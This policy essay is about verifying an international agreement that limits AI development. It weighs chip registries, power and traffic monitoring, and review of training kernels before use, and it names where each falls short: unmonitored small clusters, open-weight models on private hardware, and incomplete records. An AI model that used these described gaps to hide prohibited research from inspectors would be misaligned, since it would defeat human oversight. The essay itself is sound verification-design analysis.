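Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They considered this manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to contribute substantially to such work.

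That may well have been true of the models of August 2025, since the acceleration METR found at Anthropic began only around October 2025. The judgment looks much weaker for the models of late 2026. METR now attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and The Indian Express reports that users of the newest internal model estimated twice the productivity gain that staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced the results of published research about 20% of the time in a 2024 test and scored close to the maximum on the same test fifteen months later.

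The draft leaves inference on existing models mostly unrestricted because it assumes that these models contribute little to AI research, and the evidence no longer supports that assumption. Their contribution may still be small, but that possibility is not enough to justify the draft's approach. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls as low as 1.1x depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, as Lorica notes. People still direct the work, and reproducing a result is easier than finding one. The pace is also measured in benchmark scores, which are not the same as progress toward superintelligence.

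The problem would be largest at companies with the strongest models. If an agreement took effect now, Anthropic could keep using the unreleased models it finished between July and October 2026. People outside these companies would have weaker models, but Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop anyone from using models whose weights are already public. One such model, Kimi K3, wrote kernels in D2K-Bench that ran about half as fast as experts' kernels.

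#### Proposals for verifying workloads

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centers keep a registry of what their chips have done. An operator would give a second data center, trusted by both sides, enough information to repeat part of a workload and compare the results. Ideally, the trusted data center would report only whether the results matched. The main drawback is that it would need access to the code, which in some circumstances a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

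Inspectors would have difficulty repeating a kernel search, because a language model can write different code each time, as GPT-6 Astra did when it replaced Triton's compiler. They would need the stored candidate kernels, which they could compile, test and time again. These checks could confirm that the recorded work took place, but not that the record was complete or that the kernels were permitted.

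*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining sensors outside the chips with logs of network traffic. Inspectors would look for declared workloads that run too slowly or use too much power, either of which could mean that the chips were also doing something else. Faster kernels make this harder because inspectors have to know how fast a workload should run to recognize that it is too slow. They would need up-to-date timings for the best kernels, including those that companies keep secret.

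Both reports describe possible inspection methods rather than systems in use. The draft calls research on verification "nascent" and estimates that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Companies already monitor how customers use their models, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. Prohibited kernel work is also much harder to detect this way than work on biological weapons, because so many people have a legitimate reason to ask for faster code.

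### What a kernel search would show an inspector

A search needs a capable model, a way to compile and time kernels on the target chip, an evaluation harness and somewhere to store candidates. Each of these leaves some evidence:

| Part of the search | What an inspector could see | What the inspection could expose | Similar ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Long series of requests containing kernel code, compiler errors and timings | Prompts and source code, including those of unrelated customers | Fixing any GPU program, from a game to a weather model |
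| Compilation and timing | Many short runs, often on one GPU at a time | Very little, if inspectors only measure power and network traffic | Performance tests and autotuning |
| Evaluation harness | The operation, input sizes, chip, baseline and permitted error | The input sizes, which can reveal a model's design | The test files of any software project |
| Stored candidates | Each kernel with its timing and the kernel it came from | The company's best code, and possibly a banned method | The version history of any program |

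Chips are the easiest thing to monitor without reading anyone's code. Amazon's team concluded that measurements limit a large search more than the number of agents does, so a search on the scale of CompoundingKernel would need a lot of GPU time. But a small search needs few chips. Sakana's later system used four H100s for about an hour and a half per kernel, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run about 64 such searches a day.

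The model's logs contain more detail, but inspecting them would intrude far more on privacy. To find kernel searches among all of a provider's customers, inspectors would have to scan a lot of unrelated code, and they would miss anyone who runs an open model on private hardware. It would be more reasonable to scan the logs only at companies that already have to declare their chips.

The test harness probably gives inspectors the most information for the least intrusion. It is usually short and often written by people, and it shows what the search was for. A harness that tests the exchange of compressed results between distant GPUs would be a reason to ask questions, while almost anyone could have one for matrix multiplication. However, the input sizes can reveal the width of a model's layers, and architecture is one of the few things Anthropic normally withholds from its METR evaluators.

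The archive of candidates could show when an agent first used a banned method and what it did next. It is also the most dangerous record to hand over, because an inspector who reads it learns the method. Inspectors could check little if a search kept few records, so the rule would have to require companies to keep records.

### Reviewing the kernel before use

Inspectors could instead check a kernel when a company wants to use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP. They would already have the training code. It wouldn't matter whether a specialist, an agent or an autotuner wrote the kernel, or whether anyone understood it at the time. Inspectors would also have much less to check, because a search like AVO's tries hundreds of directions, but a company would submit only the kernel it wanted to use.

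Reading even those kernels would be slow. Suppose a run uses 50 kernels of 7,000 lines each, the median length in Amazon's project. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take one person 1,750 hours, or about 44 weeks of full-time work. By contrast, Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on sixteen H100s with 8-bit arithmetic.

Software could do much of this checking. If the approved list includes standard attention, a tool that proves two programs equivalent could show that a new kernel computes standard attention, and inspectors would not have to read its 7,000 lines. Volta, the tool used in the experiment that bypassed Triton's compiler, verified most but not all of the kernels in that experiment. Inspectors would have to read or reject any kernel the tool could not verify, and the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the tool.

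Inspectors can't detect every restricted gain with an equivalence proof. Some of the AI-written kernels for Muon computed the same result with fewer operations, which is an algorithmic gain. Inspectors would therefore also need to count the operations and compare the total with the approved method's. They would need to time the kernel only if the rule depended on its speed, and they would have to do the timing themselves because developers' reported speedups are often unreliable.

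An automated search may also find a better kernel after the run has started. Inspectors could forbid changes until the run ends, which would waste some chip time, or approve in advance any kernel that passes the equivalence proof and the operation count. The draft's provision for small changes during a run seems to allow this.

Reviewing kernels this way misses research that never reaches an approved run. It doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP or kernels used only to run existing models, and nobody would submit a kernel meant for secret training across small clusters. The review also happens after a method has been discovered, so it can prevent a company from using the method but can't erase it from archives or from people's memories.

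For ordinary training kernels, though, the review is much more practical than watching every search, and it puts little burden on people who don't train large models. Companies running large searches at declared sites could keep the instructions, harnesses and archives from each search. If a reviewer then found an unapproved method in a submitted kernel, inspectors could ask for the records of the search that produced it without examining the company's other searches.
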